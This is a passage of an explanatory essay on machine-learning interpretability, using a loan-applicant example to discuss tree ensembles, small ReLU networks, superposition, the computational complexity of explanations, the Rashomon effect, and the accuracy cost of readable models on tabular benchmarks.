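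A person can still follow a single application through the forest. With 500 trees and ten questions on each path, they would have to answer 5,000 easy questions and average 500 percentages. Those answers would fully and correctly record the computation, but the applicant could not use them as a reason for the decision.

*Boosting*, the method behind an EBM's curves, adds up trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. In ordinary boosting the trees combine features, and a later tree may make no sense without the earlier ones. Suppose the total starts at 1.4. One tree subtracts 0.9 for a late payment, the next subtracts 0.7 for heavy debts in people under 30, and a third adds 0.2 for heavy debts in people with a late payment. If all three apply to an applicant, the total is 0, which corresponds to a probability of 50%. The third tree reduces the penalty because the first two together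 subtracted too much. Someone who looked only at that tree would wrongly conclude that heavy debts help people who pay late.

### A network with two hidden units

A neural network consists of units that each multiply their inputs by weights, add the products and a constant called the bias, and pass the sum, z, through a fixed function. The most common simple choice is the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Engineers call the units between the input and the output "hidden", although anyone who has the weights can see them.

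This network has two inputs and two hidden units, A and B. The inputs are x₁, the number of late payments, and x₂, the share of income spent on debts, measured in tenths.

> A = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 3)
>
> B = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 1)
>
> s = 2 − 0.8A − 0.5B

For the applicant, x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 4.5. Unit A gives 1 + 4.5 − 3 = 2.5. Unit B gives max(0, 2 − 4.5 + 1) = max(0, −1.5) = 0. The total s is 2 − 0.8 × 2.5 = 0, which the logistic formula turns into 50%, the same answer the scorecard gave.

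The calculation is no harder than the scorecard's, and the network has only nine weights, counting the biases. But it is already difficult to see what the network does. This is how her probability changes if she reduces her debts:

| Debts as a share of income | 45% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Probability of repaying | 50% | 77% | 82% | 73% | 62% |

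Paying off debts helps her until they fall to 20% of her income, but paying off more after that hurts her. Perhaps past borrowers with late payments and few debts repaid less often, or the reversal may be an accident of training. Few people would notice it by looking at the nine weights.

This happens because the units switch on and off. When A is on and B is off, the network reduces to s = 4.4 − 0.8x₁ − 0.8x₂, which is as readable as any linear model. When A is off and B is on, the formula is s = 1.5 − x₁ + 0.5x₂, and debts (x₂) have the opposite effect. Two units have four on-off patterns, each with its own formula. Given enough inputs, thirty units can have about a billion patterns.

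The weights of a network are also harder to interpret than the points on a scorecard. Double everything that goes into A, and halve the weight on what comes out:

> A = max(0, 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 6)
>
> s = 2 − 0.4A − 0.5B

Unit A now outputs 5 for the applicant instead of 2.5, but its contribution is still 2, because 0.4 × 5 equals 0.8 × 2.5. The network's output is also unchanged for every other applicant, because doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output. Any other positive factor would work too. The weight on late payments in unit A could therefore be 1, 2 or 1,000 in networks that give identical answers, so its size means nothing by itself. On a scorecard, by contrast, doubling the late-payment points would change people's scores. A developer could remove the ambiguity by fixing a scale for each unit, but standardizing the numbers would not show what the unit represents.

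### Concepts without a unit of their own

Larger networks arrange units in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. This also makes them harder to read, because the inputs to units after the first layer have no names. In the small network, unit A adds up late payments and debts, but a unit in the fortieth layer of a larger network adds up the unnamed outputs of units in the thirty-ninth.

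A model can also have too many parameters (weights and biases) for a person to read. Kimi K2, a language model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them to process each word or piece of a word. Reading all the parameters aloud at one per second would take more than 31,000 years.

Networks usually use a *distributed representation*, in which a concept corresponds to a pattern across many units. For example, one unit might hold the sum of two quantities and another their difference. Later layers can recover both quantities exactly, even though neither unit represents either of them. Size would matter less if each unit stood for one recognizable thing, because a reader could then look up the relevant units and ignore the rest.

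*Superposition* goes further and packs more features into a layer than it has dimensions, that is, more than the number of values it can hold. (A feature here is anything the network keeps track of, not just an input.) Three features can share two numbers if each one has its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the others:

| Feature | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Legal language | 1 | 0 |
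| Cooking | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| The color red | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To measure how strongly a feature is present, a later unit multiplies each of the two numbers by the matching number in that feature's own pair and adds the results. If a text is only about cooking, the reading for cooking is 1 and the other two readings are −0.5, which a ReLU sets to zero, so the network recovers the right feature perfectly. If the text is about both cooking and law, both readings fall to 0.5. The scheme works as long as few features are present at once, and most passages of text leave out nearly all possible topics. A layer with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions than dimensions if the directions only need to be nearly at right angles to one another, and these interfere much less than the three in the example.

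The first number in the table is positive for legal language and negative for both cooking and red, so it has no single meaning. In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) expect such mixed units to result from training highly connected networks with more things to represent than units. They conclude that attempts to find a concept in one part of a network will typically fail. They argue for a different kind of hardware on which models would be less entangled, which gives them a reason to stress the difficulty. A concept with no unit of its own may still have a direction, and methods for decoding networks look for such directions.

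### How hard it is to answer questions about a model

These examples suggest that networks are harder to explain than trees, but they do not prove it. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, looked for a proof in the theory of how computing time grows with the size of a problem. They considered models that take yes-or-no features and return a yes-or-no decision, and asked how hard it is for a computer to answer questions such as these:

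- What is the smallest number of features that would have to change to flip the decision?
- What is the smallest set of features that fixes the decision, so that it would stay the same whatever the values of all the others?

They also studied the related tasks of checking whether a given set of features fixes the decision and counting how many ways of filling in the remaining features lead to a "yes".

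They compared three kinds of model. Decision diagrams are like trees, but their branches can merge again. No path through a diagram repeats a question. Linear classifiers compare a weighted sum with a cut-off. Multilayer networks consist of ReLU layers like the one above.

| | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the decision | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
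| Smallest set that fixes it | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check whether a given set fixes it | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Count the ways to get a "yes" | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means that some algorithm solves the problem in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For an *NP-complete* problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. For a *coNP-complete* problem, a computer can quickly check a counterexample. For a *Σ₂ᵖ-complete* problem, nobody knows a method that quickly checks a proposed solution in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. *#P-complete* problems ask for the number of solutions and are probably harder still.

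The easy entries have simple algorithms. For a tree, the algorithm starts at the leaves and works upward, recording at each question the fewest answers that would have to change from there down to reach the opposite decision. The number at the top is the size of the smallest change. For a linear classifier, the algorithm ranks the features by how much each one supports the current decision, then changes them in that order until the decision flips. If changing the top three doesn't flip it, changing any other three won't either.

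No such shortcut is known for networks, because they can compute logical operations. If the inputs are 0 or 1, a unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) returns 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it acts as a logical AND. A unit that computes max(0, 1 − x) acts as a NOT. Networks built from these units can reproduce any logical circuit, so a method that quickly counted the inputs that produce a "yes" from any network would do the same for any circuit. Computer scientists have looked for such a method for decades without success.

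The NP-complete entry for decision diagrams is the most surprising, since it already holds for ordinary decision trees. The answers along an applicant's path always determine the decision, but some may be irrelevant. Suppose a tree first tests whether an applicant owns a home and then, on both branches, rejects anyone with a late payment. A rejected applicant's path includes home ownership, though the late payment alone determines the decision. This is obvious in a small tree, but in a large one there may be exponentially many sets of features to try, even though a computer can easily check any one of them.

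Whether a linear classifier or a decision diagram is easier to analyze also depends on the question. The smallest fixing set is easier to find for a linear classifier, and counting is easier for a diagram. But Barceló and colleagues also showed that counting becomes feasible for linear classifiers whose weights are small whole numbers, as the points on a scorecard usually are.

Deeper networks appear to be harder to interpret than shallow ones. The table doesn't show this difference because its entries for networks hold even for those with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues used a finer scale of difficulty and found that the smallest input change that flips a network's output is harder to compute for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. Their result depends on another unproven assumption, about that scale, and on a limit to the number of digits in each weight.

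### Ensembles and additive models

A forest that decides by majority vote is about as hard to explain as a neural network. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, put tree ensembles in the same complexity classes as multilayer networks for all four tasks in the table. The result holds even if every tree is tiny, because the difficulty comes from combining the trees.

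Limiting the number of trees helps more. If that number is fixed, every task in the table except finding the smallest fixing set can be done in polynomial time, because the computer can go through the combinations of leaves. But the exponent grows with the number of trees. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, and ten such trees have 10²⁰. For linear classifiers, finding the smallest flipping change is NP-complete even for two that vote together, and finding the smallest fixing set is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for five.

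Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when interpretability matters. This advice is sensible if a computer will produce the explanations, but someone who wants to read the trees may prefer shallow ones.

The way an ensemble combines its models' outputs can also determine whether an explanation is feasible. *Shapley values* divide the credit for a prediction among the features by averaging each feature's effect over every order of adding them. The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of its parts' Shapley values, so when boosted trees add up to a number, a computer can treat each tree separately and get exact results quickly. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) showed that it can also split this work efficiently among many processors. A majority vote is not a sum, and the 2025 results on ensembles include a proof that Shapley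 values are hard to compute when trees vote on a class.

Marzouk and colleagues also studied binarized networks, whose weights and unit outputs can only be −1 or +1. Computing Shapley values for these networks is still hard when the number of layers is fixed, but takes polynomial time when the number of units per layer is fixed. Width therefore seems to make this kind of explanation harder to compute than depth does.

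Even GAMs can be hard to analyze. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found in *Additive Models Explained* that the smallest change that flips a GAM's decision can be computed in polynomial time when the GAM uses smooth piecewise curves, but that the problem is NP-complete when boosted trees or small neural networks define the curves. To see how much a change in debts could matter, the computer needs the highest and lowest points of the debt curve, which can be hard to find if a network defines it. The difference disappears if each feature takes only a short list of values, because the computer can try them all. Developers of EBMs commonly divide features into ranges, which creates such a list, so the hardness result matters less for EBMs.

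### One decision or the whole model

The questions so far concern a single decision. Explaining the whole model seems like it should be harder, and for linear classifiers it is. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) show that finding the smallest set of features that fixes the decision for every possible input is coNP-complete for linear classifiers, while the version for one decision is polynomial. A computer can calculate how much each feature contributes for one applicant, but for all applicants it has to check whether any combination of the features outside the set could change the decision.

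For trees and networks, the reverse is true, and the whole-model version is easier. It is polynomial for trees and coNP-complete for networks, while the single-decision version is NP-complete for trees and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for networks. One decision may have exponentially many fixing sets from which nothing can be removed, but a whole model has only one, which contains every feature that ever makes a difference. In practice this set may include all the features, in which case it explains very little.

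In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) relaxed the requirement so that such sets would be more useful. They look for features that fix the decision with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, averaged over a given dataset. A simple procedure then works for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network. It starts with all the features, repeatedly drops the one whose loss reduces the probability least, and stops when dropping another would take the probability below the chosen level. With 50 features, this takes at most 1,275 evaluations.

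The procedure works because learning another feature can never make decisions less predictable on average, though it can make the decision about one person less predictable. Suppose an applicant is approved for a loan. If 90% of people with her level of debt get loans, but only 60% of those who also share her late payment do, then adding the late payment makes her approval harder to predict. For single decisions by neural networks and tree ensembles, the same task is NP-hard even on a fixed dataset. The whole-model procedure guarantees that nothing can be removed from the final set, but a different set might be smaller, and the 95% figure applies only to inputs like those in the dataset.

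### Easy for a computer, hard for a person

All the hardness results concern worst cases. If the usual beliefs about these complexity classes are right, the results imply that no method is fast for every network. The networks people train might still be easier than the ones in the proofs. Barceló and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest looking for the properties that make a model hard to explain in practice.

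The results also describe what happens as models grow, so they have little bearing on small ones. A network with 20 yes-or-no inputs has only 1,048,576 possible input combinations. A computer can run the network on all of them and find the smallest change or the smallest fixing set for any decision. This doesn't make the network readable, and people may still be unable to interpret its hidden units.

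An explanation can be easy to compute but hard to grasp. For a linear classifier with thousands of features, both main questions in the table can be answered in polynomial time, but even the smallest fixing set may contain hundreds of features. Conversely, a bank clerk can read a tree with four leaves, although finding the smallest fixing set is NP-complete for trees in general. Barceló and colleagues note that interpretability usually depends on human judgment, and they do not claim that their measure is the right definition of it.

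A fixing set also does not explain how its features lead to the decision. If the applicant were told that her late payment and her debts determine the decision, she would still not know that, in the two-unit network, paying off the last fifth of her debts would count against her.

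## Why accuracy and interpretability can conflict

A lender who insists on a readable model has fewer models to choose from. This restriction can make predictions less accurate, but it can also make them more accurate, because training is less likely to pick a model that fits past borrowers only by luck.

### What a smaller class costs and saves

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analyzed this choice without defining interpretability. They assume only that someone can sort the available models into readable and unreadable ones without looking at the training data. Let H be the class of all available models and I the class of readable ones. The error R(h) of a model h is the probability that it misclassifies a new case. Then

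> lowest R(h) in H ≤ lowest R(h) in I

because the best readable model also belongs to H. If training always found the best model in a class, a readable model could at most equal an unrestricted one.

But training has only a sample to work with, so the error of a trained model has three parts:

> error = noise + approximation error + estimation error

*Noise* is the error of the best possible rule. It is above zero when the same input can have different correct outcomes, as when two people submit identical loan applications and only one of them repays. *Approximation error* is how much worse the best model in the class is than the best possible rule. *Estimation error* is how much worse the trained model is than the best model in its class. (Dziugaite and colleagues count noise as part of the approximation error.)

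Noise is the same for both classes, so it cancels out:

> cost of readability = increase in approximation error − decrease in estimation error

The first term cannot be negative, but the cost can be. Here are some invented figures for a lender:

| Class and number of past borrowers | Noise | Approximation | Estimation | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, 500 | 15% | 1% | 7% | 23% |
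| Readable models, 500 | 15% | 3% | 2% | 20% |
| All models, 50,000 | 15% | 1% | 0.7% | 16.7% |
| Readable models, 50,000 | 15% | 3% | 0.2% | 18.2% |

Requiring a readable model improves accuracy by 3 points with 500 borrowers but lowers it by 1.5 points with 50,000. Dziugaite and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why some studies found a loss of accuracy and others found a gain.

In the table, a hundred times as much data divides the estimation error by ten. This follows the usual upper bound, which is proportional to √(d/n), where n is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way. A readable subclass never has a larger d than the full class, so its bound is at least as good, though its actual estimation error may not be smaller.

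Low noise can favor the larger class. If that class contains a nearly perfect model, its bound can shrink in proportion to d/n, which is faster than √(d/n). With 10,000 examples and ignoring constants, a complex class with d = 100 that contains such a model has a bound of 100/10,000, or 1%. A simple class with d = 10 that doesn't contain one has a bound of √(10/10,000), or about 3%, even though its d is ten times smaller.

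### An example with two features

The borrowers who defeated the greedy tree algorithm also illustrate approximation error. They are spread equally over the four combinations of region and rate type, and they repay if exactly one of two features is present, living in the north or having a fixed rate:

| North? | Fixed rate? | Repays? | Best additive classifier | Four-leaf tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
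| no | no | no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | yes (wrong) | no |

An additive classifier computes s = β₀ + f₁(region) + f₂(rate type) and predicts repayment if s is above zero. To get every case right, s would have to be positive in the two middle rows and zero or negative in the two outer rows. But each pair of rows contains every value of each feature once, so the sum of s must be the same for both pairs, which is impossible if s is positive only in the middle rows. An additive classifier can therefore get at most three of the four cases right, or 75%, for example by predicting repayment when at least one feature is present.

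The tree gets all four cases right. Since a person can read both models easily, the 25-point loss in accuracy comes from requiring the model to add up separate effects for each feature. A GAM with one two-feature term would also get all four cases right.

Now suppose that chance events, such as illness or an inheritance, reverse 40% of the outcomes at random. The tree's accuracy falls to 60%, and no model can do better. The additive classifier is right 60% of the time in three rows and 40% in the fourth, which averages 55%. The noise has reduced the gap from 25 points to 5. In general, reversing a share ρ of the outcomes at random multiplies the difference in accuracy between any two models by 1 − 2ρ.

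The smaller gap is also harder to detect. The two models disagree about only a quarter of the borrowers, and the tree is correct for 60% of those. The lender would need roughly 400 held-out borrowers to distinguish a 5-point gap from chance, compared with about two dozen if there were no noise.

A small gap in accuracy can still matter. Guessing is right half the time, so without noise a model could beat guessing by up to 50 percentage points, and the additive classifier beats it by 25. With noise, the classifier gains 5 of a possible 10 points, so it misses half of the possible improvement in both cases. For a lender with a million applicants, that 5-point gap would mean 50,000 more mistakes.

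### An example with twenty features

Suppose there are 20 yes/no features, every combination is equally common, and the outcome is 1 when an odd number of features are present. Changing any one feature changes the outcome, so a fully accurate decision tree must test all 20 on every path, which takes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves. A tree that tests only 19 features on each path still has 524,288 leaves but is right only half the time, because the missing feature determines whether the count is odd. The best additive classifier is right about 59% of the time.

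Yet the rule fits in one sentence, and anyone who can count can apply it. A decision diagram, whose branches can merge again, needs only 39 questions, because it only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even. If a developer adds a feature that records whether the count is odd, a tree with two leaves is enough, though few developers would think of adding that feature unless they already suspected the rule. How much accuracy a developer gives up for readability therefore depends on the form the model has to take and the features available.

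Requiring a model to take an interpretable form can also make a good one hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give a textbook example in which a rule consists of three lists of conditions, and the answer is yes if every condition on at least one list is true. A lender might approve anyone who owns a home and has no late payments, or who has a guarantor, or who has savings. Under a standard assumption about complexity classes, no algorithm can reliably find an accurate rule of this form in polynomial time, even when one fits the data perfectly.

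A computer can do it if it may write the rule differently. The lender's rule is equivalent to a single list on which everything must be true:

- The applicant owns a home, has a guarantor or has savings.
- The applicant has no late payments, has a guarantor or has savings.

An algorithm can learn lists like this in polynomial time, although it may need more data. With 20 features there are 64,000 possible entries (40³), because each entry has three places and each place can hold any feature or its absence. The list may therefore be far too long to read. The best readable rule is just as accurate, but the lender may be unable to find it in a reasonable time.

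### Breiman's dilemma and the Rashomon effect

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Leo Breiman, who co-authored CART and invented random forests, claimed that accuracy and simplicity usually conflict in practice. He called this the Occam dilemma, after the maxim that simpler explanations are preferable. He wrote, "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods" (quoted in Rudin, 2025, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*). He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction.

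The same paper introduced the *Rashomon effect*, the existence of many different models with about the same error. Breiman named it after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. He used the effect to criticize statisticians who treat a well-fitting model as a description of how nature works. Two such statisticians could fit different models to the same data, find that both models pass the standard tests, and draw opposite conclusions.

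On loan data supplied by FICO, boosted trees and logistic regression predicted about equally well but differed in how much they relied on particular features. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, tested this by scrambling one feature at a time and measuring how much each model's loss (a measure of error) rose. Scrambling an external risk estimate raised the loss by 18% for the trees but only 2% for the regression. Scrambling a measure of revolving debt raised it by 3% for the trees and 23% for the regression.

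Rudin thinks that the Rashomon effect undermines Breiman's own dilemma. If many different models are about equally good, some of them are likely to be simple. The formal version of her argument uses the *Rashomon set*:

> Rashomon set = all models in a class with error ≤ lowest error in the class + θ

With θ = 0.01, for example, the set contains every model whose accuracy is within one percentage point of the best. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) similarly defines a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as a case where none of the accurate models is interpretable.

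### Why a large Rashomon set may contain simple models

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, offer two arguments that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain simple models. The first treats the simple models as a random sample of the complex class. If 1% of the complex class is in the Rashomon set, a random sample of 500 models has a more than 99% chance of including at least one model from that set (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). Semenova et al. call this example artificial, since nobody picks simple models at random, but they think some simple classes may be spread through larger ones in a similar way.

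The second argument uses geometry instead of chance. Models can be pictured as points on a map, with models that make similar predictions close together. The simple models are wells, and the Rashomon set is a field. If every point on the map is within 5 kilometers of a well, any field that can fit a circle with a 5-kilometer radius must contain a well. A field that can fit four such circles without overlap must contain at least four wells.

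This argument needs three assumptions:

- The Rashomon set is large enough to contain at least one such circle.
- Every good complex model has a simple model near it.
- The error changes smoothly, so that models with similar predictions have similar errors.

Semenova and colleagues call these conditions natural but acknowledge that most of them are hard to verify in practice.

Whether the two-feature example satisfies the second assumption depends on how close "near" has to be. Every additive classifier disagrees with the best rule for at least a quarter of the borrowers, so without noise the best additive classifier is 25 percentage points less accurate than the tree. With 40% noise it is only 5 points less accurate, so a Rashomon set with θ = 0.05 includes it, but one with θ = 0.01 does not. The lender's tolerance for lost accuracy therefore determines whether a simple additive model counts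 as "equally good".

The size of the Rashomon set can also be misleading, because rescaling a ReLU unit gives a network with different weights but identical predictions. Counting both enlarges the set without adding a new rule. Semenova, Rudin and Parr therefore also propose counting distinct patterns of predictions instead of distinct models.

Rudin and colleagues recommend training several different kinds of model as a rough check on whether the Rashomon set is large, because when very different algorithms give similar results, the set tends to be large. But similar results show only that a simple model may match the others, and all of them may be poor. On a few thousand examples of the 20-feature rule, logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees would all do little better than guessing, and their results would give no sign that a perfect one-sentence rule exists.

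### How noise leads to simpler models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, tried to explain why so many real datasets have large Rashomon sets. They describe four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error more variable. If a model is wrong with probability e, the variance of its mistakes is e(1 − e), which is 0.09 for an error rate of 10% and 0.24 for 40%.
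2. Greater variance makes it easier for training to pick a model that merely looks good on the training data.
3. The analyst notices that the model does worse on held-out data and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models are nearly as good as the best one, and some even simpler models may be among them.

Semenova and colleagues proved the first step for several kinds of noise and the fourth for decision trees under certain assumptions. When they flipped labels at random in four real datasets, the gap between training and held-out accuracy grew, and cross-validation (repeatedly holding out different parts of the data) selected shallower CART trees. In 19 datasets, the fraction of good models fell as the model class became more complex. Flipping up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets raised the average number of good trees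 up to a fixed depth. They say the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments rather than tight mathematical bounds.

Steps 2 and 3 apply only when data is limited. They explain why an analyst with a few thousand noisy records should prefer a simple model, but an analyst with many millions of records may be able to estimate a complex model well. In the two-feature example, the tree remains 5 points better than the additive classifier no matter how much data the lender collects.

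### Is the general trade-off a myth?

Rudin (2018), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict. She was writing mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of late payments. People have often already built useful information into such features, as with the odd-or-even feature in the 20-feature example. She also criticized a widely used chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which shows accuracy falling as explainability rises. The chart has no units on its axes and is not based on data.

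Rudin goes further in a 2025 article, arguing that the trade-off does not exist when outcomes are noisy enough to produce a large Rashomon set and simple models can approximate complex ones sufficiently well. She thinks Breiman saw a conflict because the only simple models he had in mind were linear models and CART trees. Unlike a GAM, a linear model cannot represent an effect of age that levels off, and CART's greedy search often misses the best trees. Rudin and colleagues report that CART rarely produces a tree in the Rashomon set, even when rerun on many subsamples of the data. Breiman's B for prediction may therefore be fair for CART but too low for decision trees in general. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), told him at the time that readable models could be just as accurate, but Breiman considered this an exception.

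Readability can also improve accuracy by helping people correct the data, an effect the error formula leaves out. Starting in 2007, Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City, using records that included dispatchers' typed notes and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. On the same data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. But power engineers could read the logistic regression models, and their comments helped her team correct the data and refine the problem, which improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm had.

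### Where the argument runs out

Even if a good simple model exists, the developer has to find it. Semenova, Rudin and Parr note that finding the best sparse model can be NP-hard for scorecards, rule lists and trees. But Rudin says modern algorithms can find accurate sparse trees in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets, and can even list all the good ones. The search is therefore practical for many tabular datasets of ordinary size, but this isn't guaranteed for every problem.

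The model that the theory promises may also be unreadable. In part of the 2019 paper, "simpler" means only that a model comes from a class with fewer members. A thousand randomly chosen neural networks would be a small class, but a person could read none of them. Sparse trees and scorecards are more likely to be readable. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz also distinguish simplicity from interpretability, which they consider harder to define and dependent on the field.

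Rudin qualifies her claim for problems with little noise, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph, where the correct label is not a matter of chance. She accepts that very complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language processing, and that the Rashomon effect may be weaker there. But not all low-noise problems require a complex model. Rudin and colleagues point out that almost any method does well on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the different digits are so easy to tell apart.

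They also say a trade-off is likely when a deterministic outcome follows a complicated function. Imitating an opaque model is a task of this kind, since the model always gives the same answer to the same input. A simple model will therefore usually copy it less accurately than a complex one, even if another simple model, trained on the real outcomes, would predict those outcomes as well as the opaque model does.

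Whether a problem is noisy doesn't fully determine whether a readable model will be less accurate. If 40% of the labels in the 20-feature example were flipped, the best possible accuracy would be 60%, but the best additive classifier would reach only 52%. A tree that left out one question on every path would still be no better than guessing. Even with this much noise, these simple models do not approximate the true rule.

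Developers train language models, for example, to predict the next word. This task is noisy by Rudin's definition because the same opening can continue in many ways, yet large networks are far better at it than any model small enough to read. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that many networks perform equally well but differ in their internal mechanisms, and its method adds constraints during training to obtain a readable one. A large Rashomon set therefore may not help unless it contains readable models and the developer has a way to find them. Rudin's case is strongest for tabular data about people, where sparse trees and GAMs often satisfy her second condition.

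Grote and Buchholz agree that the trade-off often disappears when examined closely, but they object that the debate has focused on predictions about people, such as reoffending and creditworthiness. They also consider medical images and scientific discovery. They think a genuine trade-off requires that no model achieves both accuracy and interpretability, and that the choice is hard because each option is better in some relevant respect. The model's purpose can make the choice easy. For instance, Rudin and colleagues accept opaque models for tracing the outlines of structures in medical images, where nobody needs a reason for the output.

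## How large the accuracy cost is in practice

To measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring a readable model, researchers have trained readable and black-box models on the same data. On tables of meaningful features, the best readable models come close to boosted trees, the default choice for decades. They are clearly less accurate than a newer kind of neural network. On raw images and text, simple readable models are far behind.

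### Comparisons on tables

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned every model, using 68,500 runs in total, or about 245 per model on each dataset. They found no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability for tabular data. An earlier study, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, compared five kinds of GAM, including EBMs, with six common models on twelve datasets and also found modern GAMs competitive.

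"No strict trade-off" is a weaker claim than "no loss of accuracy". It means that readable models can be accurate too, but they could still be slightly less accurate than opaque models on average, or much less accurate on a few datasets.

Billa and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 137 datasets for regression (predicting a number) and 79 for classification (here, choosing between two classes). They tested sixteen readable methods, counting four twice because they were used for both tasks. In regression the ranking was fairly stable, with EBMs and symbolic regression at the top. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the data, without a fixed form such as a weighted sum. In classification no method was consistently best, and even detailed measurements of a dataset did not help predict which would be.

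The study by Billa and colleagues can measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing the wrong readable model. People may mistake this for the accuracy lost by requiring a readable model if the only one they try is linear. The study cannot measure that second loss because it included no opaque models. If EBMs beat linear regression on a dataset, a neural network might do no better than the EBM or might halve its error.

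### Four descriptions of the same gap

Suppose that always guessing the more common outcome is wrong for 40% of borrowers, a GAM is wrong for 13%, and the best opaque model is wrong for 10%. Here are three ways to describe the gap between the two models:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | 90% − 87% | 3 points |
| Share of the possible improvement over guessing | (40 − 13) / (40 − 10) | 90% |
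| Improvability | (13 − 10) / 13 | 23% |

The statistician David Hand used the second measure. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), he found that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known collection of datasets. The remaining loss can still matter, since in this example the GAM makes 30% more mistakes than the opaque model.

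*Improvability* is the percentage by which the error would fall if the user switched to the best model for that dataset. It can make tiny differences look large when the error is already small. If one model has an AUC of 0.998 and the best has 0.999, their errors (1 minus the AUC) are 0.002 and 0.001, so the improvability is 50%. If the AUCs are 0.80 and 0.81, the improvability is only 5%, although the difference in AUC is ten times as large.

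*Elo*, a rating system from chess, is a fourth measure. It uses only wins and losses. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

> 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore corresponds to winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points to winning ten times out of eleven. The size of each win doesn't affect the lead. A model that beats a GAM by 0.1 percentage points on ten datasets out of eleven gets the same 400-point lead as one that beats it by 20 percentage points on the same number.

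Plain accuracy can also mislead when one outcome is rare. One of the ten datasets in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) has 284,807 records, of which 0.17% are fraudulent. A model that never predicts fraud would be 99.83% accurate on it.

### The TabArena leaderboard

TabArena is a public leaderboard whose maintainers keep adding new models. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They required a real prediction task with 500 to 250,000 training rows, and excluded duplicates, data generated by a formula, and tasks unsuited to a random split into training and test data. The error is 1 minus the AUC for yes-or-no outcomes, with other measures for outcomes that have several classes or are numerical. Elo ratings are set so that a random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000.

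The current leaders are *tabular foundation models*. Developers train these networks in advance on a very large number of tables, often synthetic ones. Given a new table, the network uses the rows with known outcomes to predict the outcomes of the other rows, without changing its weights. TabPFN-3.5, which Prior Labs released in September 2026, has 220 million parameters. Each prediction depends on those parameters and on the training rows, so nobody can follow it the way they could a scorecard.

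These are some results from an October 2026 snapshot, which Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *TabAbax*, their report on a competing model. The foundation models use default settings, and the other entries are weighted averages of several tuned versions.

| Model | Elo, all 51 datasets | Improvability | Elo, 38 classification datasets | Elo, 13 regression datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
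| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 1,948 | 3.3% | 1,929 | 2,269 |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 7.6% | 1,845 | 2,144 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 17.1% | 1,416 | 1,515 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,359 | 17.8% | 1,365 | 1,444 |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% | 1,302 | 1,150 |
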